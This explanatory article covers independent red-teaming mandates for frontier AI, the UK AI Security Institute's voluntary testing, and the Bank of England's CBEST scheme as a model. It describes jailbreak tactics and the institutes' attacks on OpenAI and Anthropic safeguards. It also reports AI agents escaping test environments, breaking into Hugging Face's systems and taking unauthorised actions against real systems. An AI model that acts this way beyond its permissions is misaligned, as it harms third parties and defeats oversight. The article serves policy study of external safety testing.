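# Independent red-teaming mandates for AI systems and their enforcement by a government AI safety institute

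## What is an independent red-teaming mandate?

An independent red-teaming mandate is a legal rule under which people independent of an AI developer red-team its system, whether or not the developer would have invited them. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system, with permission, to find weaknesses before a hostile user does. The name comes from military war games, in which American "blue teams" fought enemy "red teams". Computer security specialists adopted it for staged break-ins, and the AI field borrowed it from them, according to *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

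Most proposals for independent red-teaming mandates concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a research organisation inside a government department. AISI says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after release, and developers give it early access under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (October 2026).

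The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body within the Department of Commerce, became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. It has $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (November 2026).

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Unlike AISI and CAISI, it can use legal powers over developers.

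### How red teaming differs from other tests

Suppose a developer has trained a chatbot to refuse to write malicious software. A red-teamer asks for some, and the chatbot refuses. She then asks for it in harmless-looking pieces, claims to teach a security course, switches to another language, and keeps trying until she has working code or runs out of time. If she succeeds, the developer learns of a specific weakness in a safeguard. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions, such as refusal training, filters or monitoring. If she fails, the developer learns less, because red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none, as CSET's summary points out.

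Red teaming is one kind of evaluation, which is any structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In another kind, a capability benchmark, a tester might give the same chatbot a fixed set of 500 programming problems and count the correct answers. The score makes models easy to compare, but it reveals little about what a determined person could get out of them. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, observe that typical test sets miss jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour).

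People use the terms loosely. Many say "red teaming" when they mean finding out the most a model can do. The two activities overlap, since a tester who wants to know whether a model could help with a weapon must first get past its refusals. Others use the term only for attacks by prompt, like those that visitors to the hacker convention DEF CON tried on several language models. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* warns that this narrow usage drops part of the term's original meaning in computer security and leaves out AI systems that don't work with language.

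An audit of paperwork is even less like red teaming, because the inspector never touches the model. The inspector reads the developer's safety policy and test records, asks who signed off the release, and checks whether the company did what it claimed to do. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" more broadly, for a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which can include red teaming. Depending on how a statute defines "audit", a company might satisfy an annual audit requirement without anyone ever attacking its model.

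### Why a developer's own tests may not be enough

Developers already red-team their own models, which they know better than anyone, but Brundage and colleagues see two weaknesses in self-testing. First, members of close-knit teams share blind spots. They tend to keep doubts to themselves, explain warnings away, and test only for the dangers they have thought of. Second, the company that profits from an early release also judges whether the model is safe enough to release, and its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. In an open letter of June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind likewise wrote that their employers had "strong financial incentives" to avoid effective oversight, a passage quoted in Computer Weekly's *AI firms can't be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*.

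There is some evidence that outside testers find safety problems. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and CAISI found such problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. This does not show how many of the problems the developers would have found on their own. Several of the paper's authors also work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

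None of this requires a law if developers invite outsiders in, and some do. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promoted independent evaluation in autumn 2026. But AP noted that the companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) reports that the companies also choose who does the work.

A 2026 investigation shows the value and the limits of testing by invitation. AI agents running on OpenAI's models had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Two non-profit groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated with OpenAI's agreement. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices, extended from a planned two, to examine seven questions agreed beforehand, and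 could not query the main model involved. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. According to Reuters, they also said that the risk of deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents had affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A legal right to test would remove much of testers' reason to go easy on developers, because they would no longer depend on being invited back.

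A mandate would also cover companies that never invite outside testers. Outside testing costs money, and if only careful developers pay for it, they put themselves at a disadvantage while the public stays exposed to the risks from careless ones.

However, cooperation can give testers things that a legal order might not. AISI says its close work with AI companies has given it privileged access to how they develop models, and a developer under orders might hand over only the minimum. Outside testing also carries risks. A tester's knowledge of how to defeat a safeguard would help an attacker if it leaked, and the developer's staff must spend time keeping the arrangement secure. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, think technical controls and precautions familiar from other industries can probably contain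 both problems.

### Four rules that share the name "mandate"

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines the practice as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often "in collaboration with developers of AI". A mandate is for cases where the public cannot count on that collaboration. People use the word "mandate" for four rather different rules.

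A testing duty requires a developer to test its own product. Drug companies, for example, must run clinical trials within a framework set by the US Food and Drug Administration. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, was a weaker version for AI that required developers of certain models to share their test results with the federal government. A testing duty ensures that tests are run, but the developer still designs them, with the same incentives and blind spots as before.

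An access duty requires the developer to give outsiders access. When *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed state law, legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills that would require annual third-party audits of frontier AI companies. Such a duty may still let the developer choose and pay the outsiders.

A state testing power lets a public body do the testing itself or appoint a commissioned tester, meaning a person or firm outside both the developer and the state. For example, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars itself. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission a testing power over general-purpose AI models.

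A safe harbour is a promise, in law or in a contract, that nobody will sue, prosecute or cut off testers who act in good faith. Without one, an uninvited tester may break a developer's terms of use or the criminal law. Bommasani and colleagues favour safe harbours for outside evaluators, and so do Brundage and colleagues, provided the testers follow established good practice. However, a safe harbour does not require developers to give testers access to their systems.

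An independent red team can test a model against the developer's wishes only under an access duty or a state testing power; a political promise is not enough. In September 2026, President Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes independent evaluation as one of its four measures. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it does not specify how the reviews should work.

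### Finding, deciding and enforcing

Finding a model's weaknesses, deciding what risk is acceptable and enforcing that decision are separate jobs, and no single body has to do all three. Suppose the testers in the earlier example get working malicious software out of the chatbot on the fortieth attempt. Another team can check this finding, but the finding alone doesn't settle whether the public should accept the risk. That also depends on how many attackers the help would make more dangerous, how useful the model is to everyone else, and how much risk a society will bear. If the developer disagrees with the decision, someone must be able to hold back the release or order a repair.

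A safety institute today finds problems in AI systems. AISI exists to inform governments, and it describes its role as supporting companies' safety decisions, which the companies still make themselves. In October 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, appealed to developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who said the government's plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

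CAISI is in much the same position. The White House finished a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but the framework is voluntary, and the following month CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials had not published it. In May, when the administration was only considering such a scheme, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. That seems right, but it may understate the value of the findings, since developers did repair faults that AISI and CAISI reported, even though neither institute had the power to make them.

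There is a case for keeping testers at some distance from decision-makers. In autumn 2026, CAISI officials were asked to report informally to a White House office. AP reported that some critics feared the administration might alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the technology industry, while others thought closeness to the president could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more funding.

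### What testers can discover at each access level

How much a red team finds depends heavily on its access level, meaning how much of a system testers may reach. Access ranges from ordinary queries to internal settings, source code and model weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who holds them can run a copy. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes while processing a prompt. The names of the levels come mostly from software testing. The table combines schemes from Casper and colleagues and from Charnock and colleagues.

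| Access level | What testers can reach | What it lets them discover |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Prompts and answers; sometimes the model's written reasoning, or a version without refusal training | Jailbreaks and dangerous abilities that show in the answers; whether the model cannot do a task or merely refuses |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word; sometimes further training on the testers' own examples | More exact estimates of how often bad outputs occur; abilities that lie dormant in normal use |
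| White-box | All the internals, including weights and activations | Harmful behaviour that no prompt brought out; internal signs of deception |
| Outside-the-box | Source code, training data, documents, the developer's own test results | The origin of a fault in data or method; gaps in the developer's testing |

The line between grey-box and white-box work is not firm. Casper and colleagues count any further training of the model as white-box, but Charnock and colleagues count the simpler forms of it as grey-box.

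*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it provides evidence about the actual system and testers can use it without understanding how the system works internally. Developers and auditors disagree about whether it is enough. While lobbying over the draft AI Act in 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. They argue that testers can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, and that a developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

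Goyal and colleagues have since tested this by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much access each auditor had to the internals of the model under test, how many queries it could make and how large it was. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than deeper access in estimating whether a model treated two groups differently. Access was decisive in catching a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. In a third experiment, on lies told by four large language models, access to one hidden layer (an internal stage of the computation) was crucial, but access to further layers was not. The first two experiments used small classifiers, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier models, which are far more complex. Still, the results suggest that a law should set the level of access according to what the testers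 are looking for, and that requiring full access every time would add little.

Whatever access testers have, a short testing period limits what they can do with it. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In one to three weeks, testers can often find only the obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

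Deeper access also exposes more of what a developer wants to keep secret. A skilled tester may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from next-word probabilities alone. To limit this exposure, testers can do much of the work on the developer's premises or through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) argues that policymakers must themselves mandate how much access auditors get, with safeguards such as security clearances for anyone who does grey- or white-box work on highly capable models.

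## What can the UK's AI Security Institute do without legal powers?

AISI can test the models that developers voluntarily share with it, report weaknesses to the developers and advise ministers. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it cannot demand access to a model, order a fix or delay a release, and only legislation could change that.

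### How AISI works

Rishi Sunak's government set up the institute (AISI) in November 2023, the month of the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. By February 2024 AISI had begun testing models before their release, according to its own record of its work. It had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and now has more than 100 technical staff. Some came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut to join, according to Mint's *AI oversight* (September 2026). Their experience helps AISI understand the systems it tests, though some may judge a former employer's work.

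The government renamed the institute in February 2025 but gave it no powers over companies. AISI has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing programmes worth more than £1.5 billion.

Developers give AISI access under voluntary agreements. By August 2026 it had reached agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to an article from CEPA, a US think tank, whose author holds a Google-funded fellowship. Google DeepMind expanded its collaboration in December 2025 through a memorandum of understanding, which usually records intentions without creating enforceable duties. The Microsoft agreement of May 2026 covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and research on how society can withstand harm from AI.

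*Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a written answer to Parliament in April, put the number of models tested at over 30. In August the minister said that Britain was the only country outside the US with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies (IBTimes UK, *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*). The exceptions could matter. In evidence to Parliament in July, Narayan named Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI as the companies providing early access (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). Meta is on neither his list nor CEPA's. In August it emerged that a Meta model had got onto the internet during a security test and exploited a weakness in another organisation's service.

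AISI can test an open-weight model without anyone's agreement, because anyone can download it. A developer can refuse AISI access to a model only if it keeps the weights private. In July 2026, AISI reported that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier.

### How outsiders take part

AISI does much of its testing with its own staff, but it also pays and works with outsiders. In October 2024 it invited researchers from universities, industry and civil society to apply for grants of up to £200,000 to study AI's wider effects on society, and it announced 20 awards the following April. In November 2024 it offered outside applicants a cash bounty for new tests of dangerous capabilities and for software that helps a model act as an agent. It has also paid for specific work, such as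 a study by the research group Epoch AI of how researchers expect AI to automate their own field.

The largest scheme is the Alignment Project, which funds research into making AI systems behave as their designers intend. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million, and by February 2026 it had £27 million and was funding 60 projects. Its backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's release *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund pays for general research, and company money would be a more serious problem if it paid for tests of the companies' own models.

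AISI conducts some tests jointly with outside organisations. With its US counterpart, it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and it published the evaluations in November and December 2024. In July 2025 it reported on an international exercise that tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. It has also worked with Irregular, a private security firm, on how much computing a test needs to reveal what a model can do in a cyberattack.

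AISI chooses the subject and size of its grants and bounties, but the developer of an unreleased model decides what testers can access, and AISI cannot pass on access it does not control. The grants and bounties therefore mostly fund research and test methods. They do not give an outside red team the right to attack a particular company's next model, which a state testing power could give to a commissioned tester.

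### What voluntary tests changed

The fullest accounts of what AISI's red-teamers achieved come from the companies they tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each described their work with AISI and CAISI. The institute's own notice, *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, confirmed that both companies had given it in-depth access, including to non-public tools and safeguard details, but referred readers to the companies' websites for the findings.

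AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The work covered ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users and was released in July, and GPT-5, released in August. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. The testers could also read the written reasoning of the models that monitor users' conversations. OpenAI switched off individual defences so that they could examine the others separately, and stopped its systems from banning their accounts.

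The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of questions, and it produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Depending on the vulnerability, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained the classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for harmful content. By the end, AISI judged the safeguards as a whole substantially stronger. An attacker could still get past them, but developing a universal attack would set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably notice and ban the account.

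OpenAI's account does not fully support CEPA's more dramatic description of these results. CEPA's article says that the vulnerabilities would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing GPT-5. OpenAI describes repairs that continued through both releases, but does not say that it finished all of them in time. The vulnerabilities would help someone develop biological weapons only if the model were capable of giving that help. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and had applied its stricter safeguards as a precaution.

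It is also hard to tell how many of the faults OpenAI would have found without AISI, because the company and its other partners spent more than 5,000 hours testing the same biological safeguards. But OpenAI says AISI's unusual access helped the institute find failures that malicious users would have had much more trouble finding. That is a reason to value the access, but it also means some of the faults posed less danger in practice than a count of them suggests.

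Anthropic worked with the two institutes for longer. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes about a year of tests on Constitutional Classifiers, the company's system for spotting and blocking jailbreaks. The institutes attacked several early versions, including ones protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and continued after release. They had models at every level of protection, from none to full, so they could develop an attack on an undefended model and then refine it against stronger defences. Anthropic also gave them design documents, a list of known vulnerabilities, detailed content rules and the scores that the classifiers assigned to their attempts. The teams were in daily contact at critical times.

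Anthropic describes five kinds of finding by AISI and CAISI, but does not say how many weaknesses they found. It patched some individually. In one case it rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only one example of a wider class of attack. The rebuild is stronger evidence of the institutes' influence than a count of bugs would be, since a company has little reason to redesign a defence over a trivial fault.

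In both cases, the testers got internal documents, which count as outside-the-box access, and signals from inside the safeguards that ordinary users never see. Neither company lists model weights or activations among the things it provided. That may not have mattered much for testing whether a determined user could get past the safeguards, but it would matter more for testing whether a model was hiding something.

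Safeguards improved over the period. AISI's red-teamers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in a later one, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). How much of that is due to AISI is unclear, because the companies also had their own reasons to strengthen their defences. Every system AISI had tested could still be bypassed in some way. Two months later, AISI published an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

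### The law that did not come

While AISI was building up this voluntary work, Keir Starmer's Labour Party won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised safety through "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). By December 2025 the government had not introduced a bill to do this. The LabourList article, an opinion piece by a supporter of regulation, attributes this to competing priorities.

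Ministers' answers in Parliament had by then moved away from the promise. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a minister in the department, replied that existing expert regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", without saying yes or no (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). Narayan gave much the same answer in April 2026 to a question about compulsory independent safety assessments.

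Regulation at the point of use makes sense for software that helps a bank decide who gets a loan, for example, because a financial regulator already supervises the bank. It works less well for an unreleased frontier model, because the model has no particular use yet and the danger may come from someone who would never ask a regulator's permission.

In December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties backed a campaign by the pressure group Control AI for tighter rules. The department replied that AI was already regulated and that its framework could keep up with the technology, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. Starmer left office in July 2026 without bringing in the promised law. Two months into Andy Burnham's premiership, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that there was still no movement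 on a government bill.

Accidents that summer made the government's position harder to justify. Agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and in July agents in AISI's own tests took unauthorised action against real people and systems. In August Narayan defended voluntary testing but said ministers would consider regulation if the existing arrangements stopped protecting the public. He did not say what would count as failure, so the remark put some pressure on developers without committing the government to anything.

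In September, researchers and lawmakers at an event in Parliament called for licences for advanced AI and a statutory footing for AISI (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, though such bills rarely pass without government support. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed a last-resort power to shut down a malfunctioning model. The government rejected the idea, arguing that blocking a model in Britain would not stop people elsewhere from developing or misusing it. Officials added that they were exploring whether "targeted interventions" might be needed (Nation.Cymru, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'*).

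The argument about other countries has some force against a shutdown power but less against a testing requirement, because a test can reveal a fault that the developer then repairs for users everywhere. The work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards led to such repairs.

Even without powers over developers, AISI has the prime minister's attention. Its directors, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026), described the growing risks to Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They told him that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed these would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham read part of their assessment to a committee of MPs, and by the end of November he was speaking about the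 danger in much stronger terms than his predecessor's ministers had.

Burnham's first priority was an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he wanted the G20 group of large economies to adopt during Britain's presidency in 2027. One of its four principles would be that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. At home, he created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. He also offered AISI's help to companies that wanted independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (December 2026). The G20 leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long to act. He would also need the agreement of President Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is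 at an AI tipping point*.

The clearest refusal to require testing by law came from Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, on 6 December 2026. The day before, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had suggested that developers must allow independent testing of their models. When a BBC interviewer asked Reynolds whether the law could force them to, he said such a law might make Britain lose access to frontier models, which companies develop mainly in the US and China. He added that having rules but "no one to regulate" would be as bad as having companies but no rules. Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports the exchange.

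### Would compulsion work better?

Reynolds's warning is an untested prediction, since Britain has never tried a compulsory regime. But the voluntary approach has not made access secure. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in autumn 2026 AISI lost early access to new American models for 17 days after the White House asked developers to hold them back. No British law had provoked this. A law might still make a future loss longer or more likely, so Reynolds's concern is reasonable, but he compared compulsion with a more secure voluntary arrangement than Britain actually had.

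Supporters of voluntary testing have a better argument in the quality of the cooperation. Anthropic gave AISI a list of its known vulnerabilities. A company might hesitate to give the same list to a body that could fine it or block its product, and its lawyers would probably want to read every document first. Engineers who trust each other can also work quickly. When CAISI found two security flaws in the released version of ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI fixed them within one business day. A formal order, with notice periods and a right of appeal, would probably not lead to a fix as quickly.

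The depth of access varies widely, however. AISI spent months on OpenAI's biological safeguards but had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Companies seem to give the most access when testers are strengthening a defence that the company already wants to improve. They have more to lose when testers are assessing whether a model should be released at all, since an unfavourable finding could delay the launch.

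Voluntary testing still involves legal caution and bargaining. AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to Mint. METR and Redwood Research had to agree their questions with OpenAI before they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. A statute would bring disputes over what an order allows, but testers now have to keep the developer willing to cooperate, which can limit them just as much and is harder for outsiders to see.

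Critics also object that developers can ignore what AISI finds. In the published record so far, developers have mostly acted on the findings. OpenAI and Anthropic made repairs, and Narayan told Parliament that AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes" before deployment. But in these cases the developer could fix the fault and keep its product. Neither company's account describes a finding that stopped a release, or a disagreement in which AISI wanted a stronger repair than the company would make. A power to compel would matter in those cases, and the public has no way of knowing whether any have occurred.

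The lack of public information is a serious weakness, though secrecy is sometimes necessary because publishing a working jailbreak before it is fixed would help attackers. AISI does release some unwelcome results. CEPA notes that AISI published its evaluation of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, within a week of getting access. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. It has also released its testing software, Inspect, so other researchers can examine and reuse its methods. Yet the titles and summaries of its posts up to late October 2026 name only about a dozen models, although it had tested more than 30 by April. Some of the other results appear in combined reports or in the developers' own publications, but a reader can't tell which weaknesses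 remain unfixed. Compulsion alone would not solve this, because a statute could keep every finding confidential. A duty to publish at least a summary once repairs are in place would solve it, and AISI could ask for that in its voluntary agreements today.

Voluntary testing has worked best when developers want help and are willing to repair the faults found. It cannot reach a company that refuses to take part, and it is largely untested where safety conflicts with a launch date. A law could keep the present arrangements for willing companies and allow access orders against the others. Companies might disclose less if the information could be used to support an order against them. But they have been cooperating under some threat of legislation since at least August 2026, when Narayan declined to rule it out. In September, for example, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according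 to the government's statement in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. Keeping AISI as a technical adviser and giving the legal powers to a separate regulator could help protect companies' candour. The Commons business committee proposed this division in autumn 2026, according to Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

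## Where does UK law already require or permit outsiders to run attack tests?

No UK law requires AI developers to open their models to outside attackers. Under a scheme called CBEST, British financial regulators put banks through staged cyberattacks by hired specialists. The regulators direct these tests but do not carry them out or pay for them. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets ministers protect people who test AI systems for illegal images, because such testing can otherwise be a crime, but it does not require anyone to run these tests.

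### How regulators test banks

CBEST is an attack-testing scheme used since 2014 by the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms behave. Specialists work out who might attack an institution and how, then imitate those attackers against the systems it uses every day. The scheme also covers the payment and clearing systems that connect banks.

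The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, an overview for participating firms, describes three situations in which a firm may be tested. The PRA and FCA regularly agree a list of firms to test, based on their current priorities. They can also ask for a test after a cyber incident, to check that the firm has repaired the damage. A firm can also ask to be tested, subject to the regulator's agreement.

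A test on the regulators' list begins with a letter to the firm, which then has 40 working days to contact its supervisors. The firm next forms a control group of a few senior people, who manage the test and are the only staff who know about it. The regulator must approve anyone who joins or leaves the group. The test is kept secret from other staff because it also measures whether the firm's security staff notice an attack and respond well.

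The regulator and the firm settle the scope together. The regulator picks services whose failure could threaten financial stability, the firm's own soundness or its customers, so the firm can't leave out a service that the regulator considers important. For a high-street bank, one such service might be sending customers' payments. The bank, which knows its systems best, then proposes the computer systems that payments depend on and explains its choice. The two sides then agree what the testers should try to do to those systems, such as read confidential data, alter records or stop the service.

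The bank hires and pays two kinds of provider, one to gather intelligence and the other to carry out the attack. It chooses them from bids it invites, but both providers must hold CBEST accreditation. According to the *CBEST Implementation Guide*, the Bank of England oversees accreditation with CREST, a membership body for security companies. An accredited company must follow CREST's codes of conduct and employ people who have passed its examinations, who sign off the main pieces of work. Contract clauses drafted by the regulator require the bank to hand over draft and final reports on request. The testers also need the bank's permission to attack, or they could break computer misuse law.

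Testers have a reason to please the firm that chooses and pays them. CBEST therefore requires them to tell the regulator if they suspect the firm of leaving vulnerable systems out of the scope, warning its security staff about the test, altering the report or pressing for a favourable result. Testers may be reluctant to report their own customer. The regulator also attends the main meetings, which is probably a stronger protection because it can question the testers directly.

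The intelligence work takes about ten weeks. The provider looks for what a real attacker could discover, such as an exposed server or leaked customer data, and writes scenarios based on criminal groups, hostile states or disloyal employees that might target the firm. Before the attack begins, the regulator holds a three-hour workshop with the firm and both providers to review the scenarios and the draft plan.

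The attack phase takes about 14 weeks. The testers work on live systems unless there is a legal or ethical reason not to, and they usually report progress every week. The control group can pause the test at any time if it might damage a system or disrupt a service. Some scenarios stop once the testers reach a point from which they could launch a destructive attack. If the testers make slow progress, the bank can give them a "leg up", for instance by letting them past an outer defence so they have time to try the inner ones. The regulator must agree to this and the testers must record it. Such help doesn't necessarily make the test unrealistic, because a real attacker might take months to reach the same point.

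The testers usually deliver a draft report within two weeks of finishing. They explain how far they got in each scenario and what they think they could have done with more time. Before the regulator sees the report, the firm removes personal data and technical details such as server names. The regulator can still judge how serious a weakness is, but a leak from its files would be less useful to an attacker.

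The test leads to a plan to fix the weaknesses, not a pass or fail result. The firm writes the plan, the regulator comments on it, and they agree a final version. The average project takes nine to 12 months. Supervisors then follow the repairs for six to 12 months or longer, and the firm must officially confirm when it has completed them.

### What the bank tests found

The regulators don't publish findings about named firms, but they periodically report on weaknesses that several firms share. In the 13 assessments covered by the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), testers used 469 tactics successfully, an average of 36 per assessment. A single attack may involve many tactics, so the total doesn't measure how much damage a real attacker could have done.

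The testers found that some staff kept passwords in spreadsheets or open shared folders, some helpdesks barely checked who was contacting them, and some systems lacked security updates. Other firms had monitoring tools so poorly adjusted that they missed the early stages of an attack. These are basic faults, and they appeared at institutions that regulators had chosen for special attention because of their importance.

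That is good evidence that outside attackers find problems that a large, closely supervised company has missed or left unfixed. It is weaker evidence that the tests make firms safer, because the report combines results from banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructures and doesn't compare each firm with its own earlier results. Readers can't tell whether the weaknesses persisted after a previous test or were found in firms being tested for the first time.

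A critic quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called CBEST tests "limited point in time assessments" and argued that they should supplement a firm's own continuous testing. The regulators partly share this concern and advise firms to check that repairs work and to address underlying causes, because a quick fix may leave the same weakness elsewhere. However, their 2025 report adds no new requirements, so even a fault found at many firms leads only to general advice for the rest of the industry. In 2024 they introduced a companion scheme, STAR-FS, to bring similar testing to a wider range of firms.

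### The powers behind the request

The guide describes the opening letter as a request, but a bank has strong reasons to agree. It needs authorisation to operate in Britain, and the authorities requesting the test can restrict its activities. They also have formal powers to demand information, including section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which provides for reports by a "skilled person".

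A skilled person is an outside expert, often from an accounting, law or consulting firm. If the FCA doubts a bank's controls against money laundering, it can order the bank to commission a report from an expert the FCA has nominated or approved. Since 2013 it has also been able to appoint the expert itself and recover the cost from the bank. People who work for the bank or supply services to it must give the expert reasonable help. If the bank disobeys the order without a reasonable excuse, a court can treat it as if it were in contempt.

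Section 166 gives the regulator more control than CBEST does, because the regulator can choose the expert directly. But the section provides for a report and does not mention attacks on computer systems. An expert appointed under it could review a bank's defences and the records of earlier tests. Testers still need permission to break into live systems. Under CBEST, the bank gives that permission in its contracts with the testers, though in practice it is hard for a bank to refuse the regulator.

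The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, explicitly requires financial firms identified by the authorities to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years, though an authority can change the interval for a particular firm. As under CBEST, the testers attack live systems and the firm prepares a plan for repairs. If the test covers part of an important service that a supplier runs, the firm must arrange for the supplier to take part.

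DORA also requires testers to have proven expertise, a good reputation and insurance against professional mistakes, and either to hold certification from an accreditation body or to follow a formal code of conduct. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, but they must hire outsiders for every third test. The threat intelligence must always come from outside.

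With a fixed interval, testing doesn't depend on a regulator having the time or inclination to request it. CBEST's list is more flexible because regulators can concentrate on the firms that worry them most. Both approaches would need changes to suit frontier models. A developer may replace a model several times in three years, so it would be better to require tests after a serious incident or when a new model is released than at fixed intervals.

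To avoid duplicate tests, a firm that operates in several countries can ask the British regulators to run a joint CBEST test with foreign authorities. Everyone must agree on the method, and the test must meet CBEST's minimum criteria. Under DORA, authorities in EU countries can recognise a test that another member state's authority has overseen. AI developers often complain about conflicting rules, and a similar arrangement would remove one reason for them to resist a British test.

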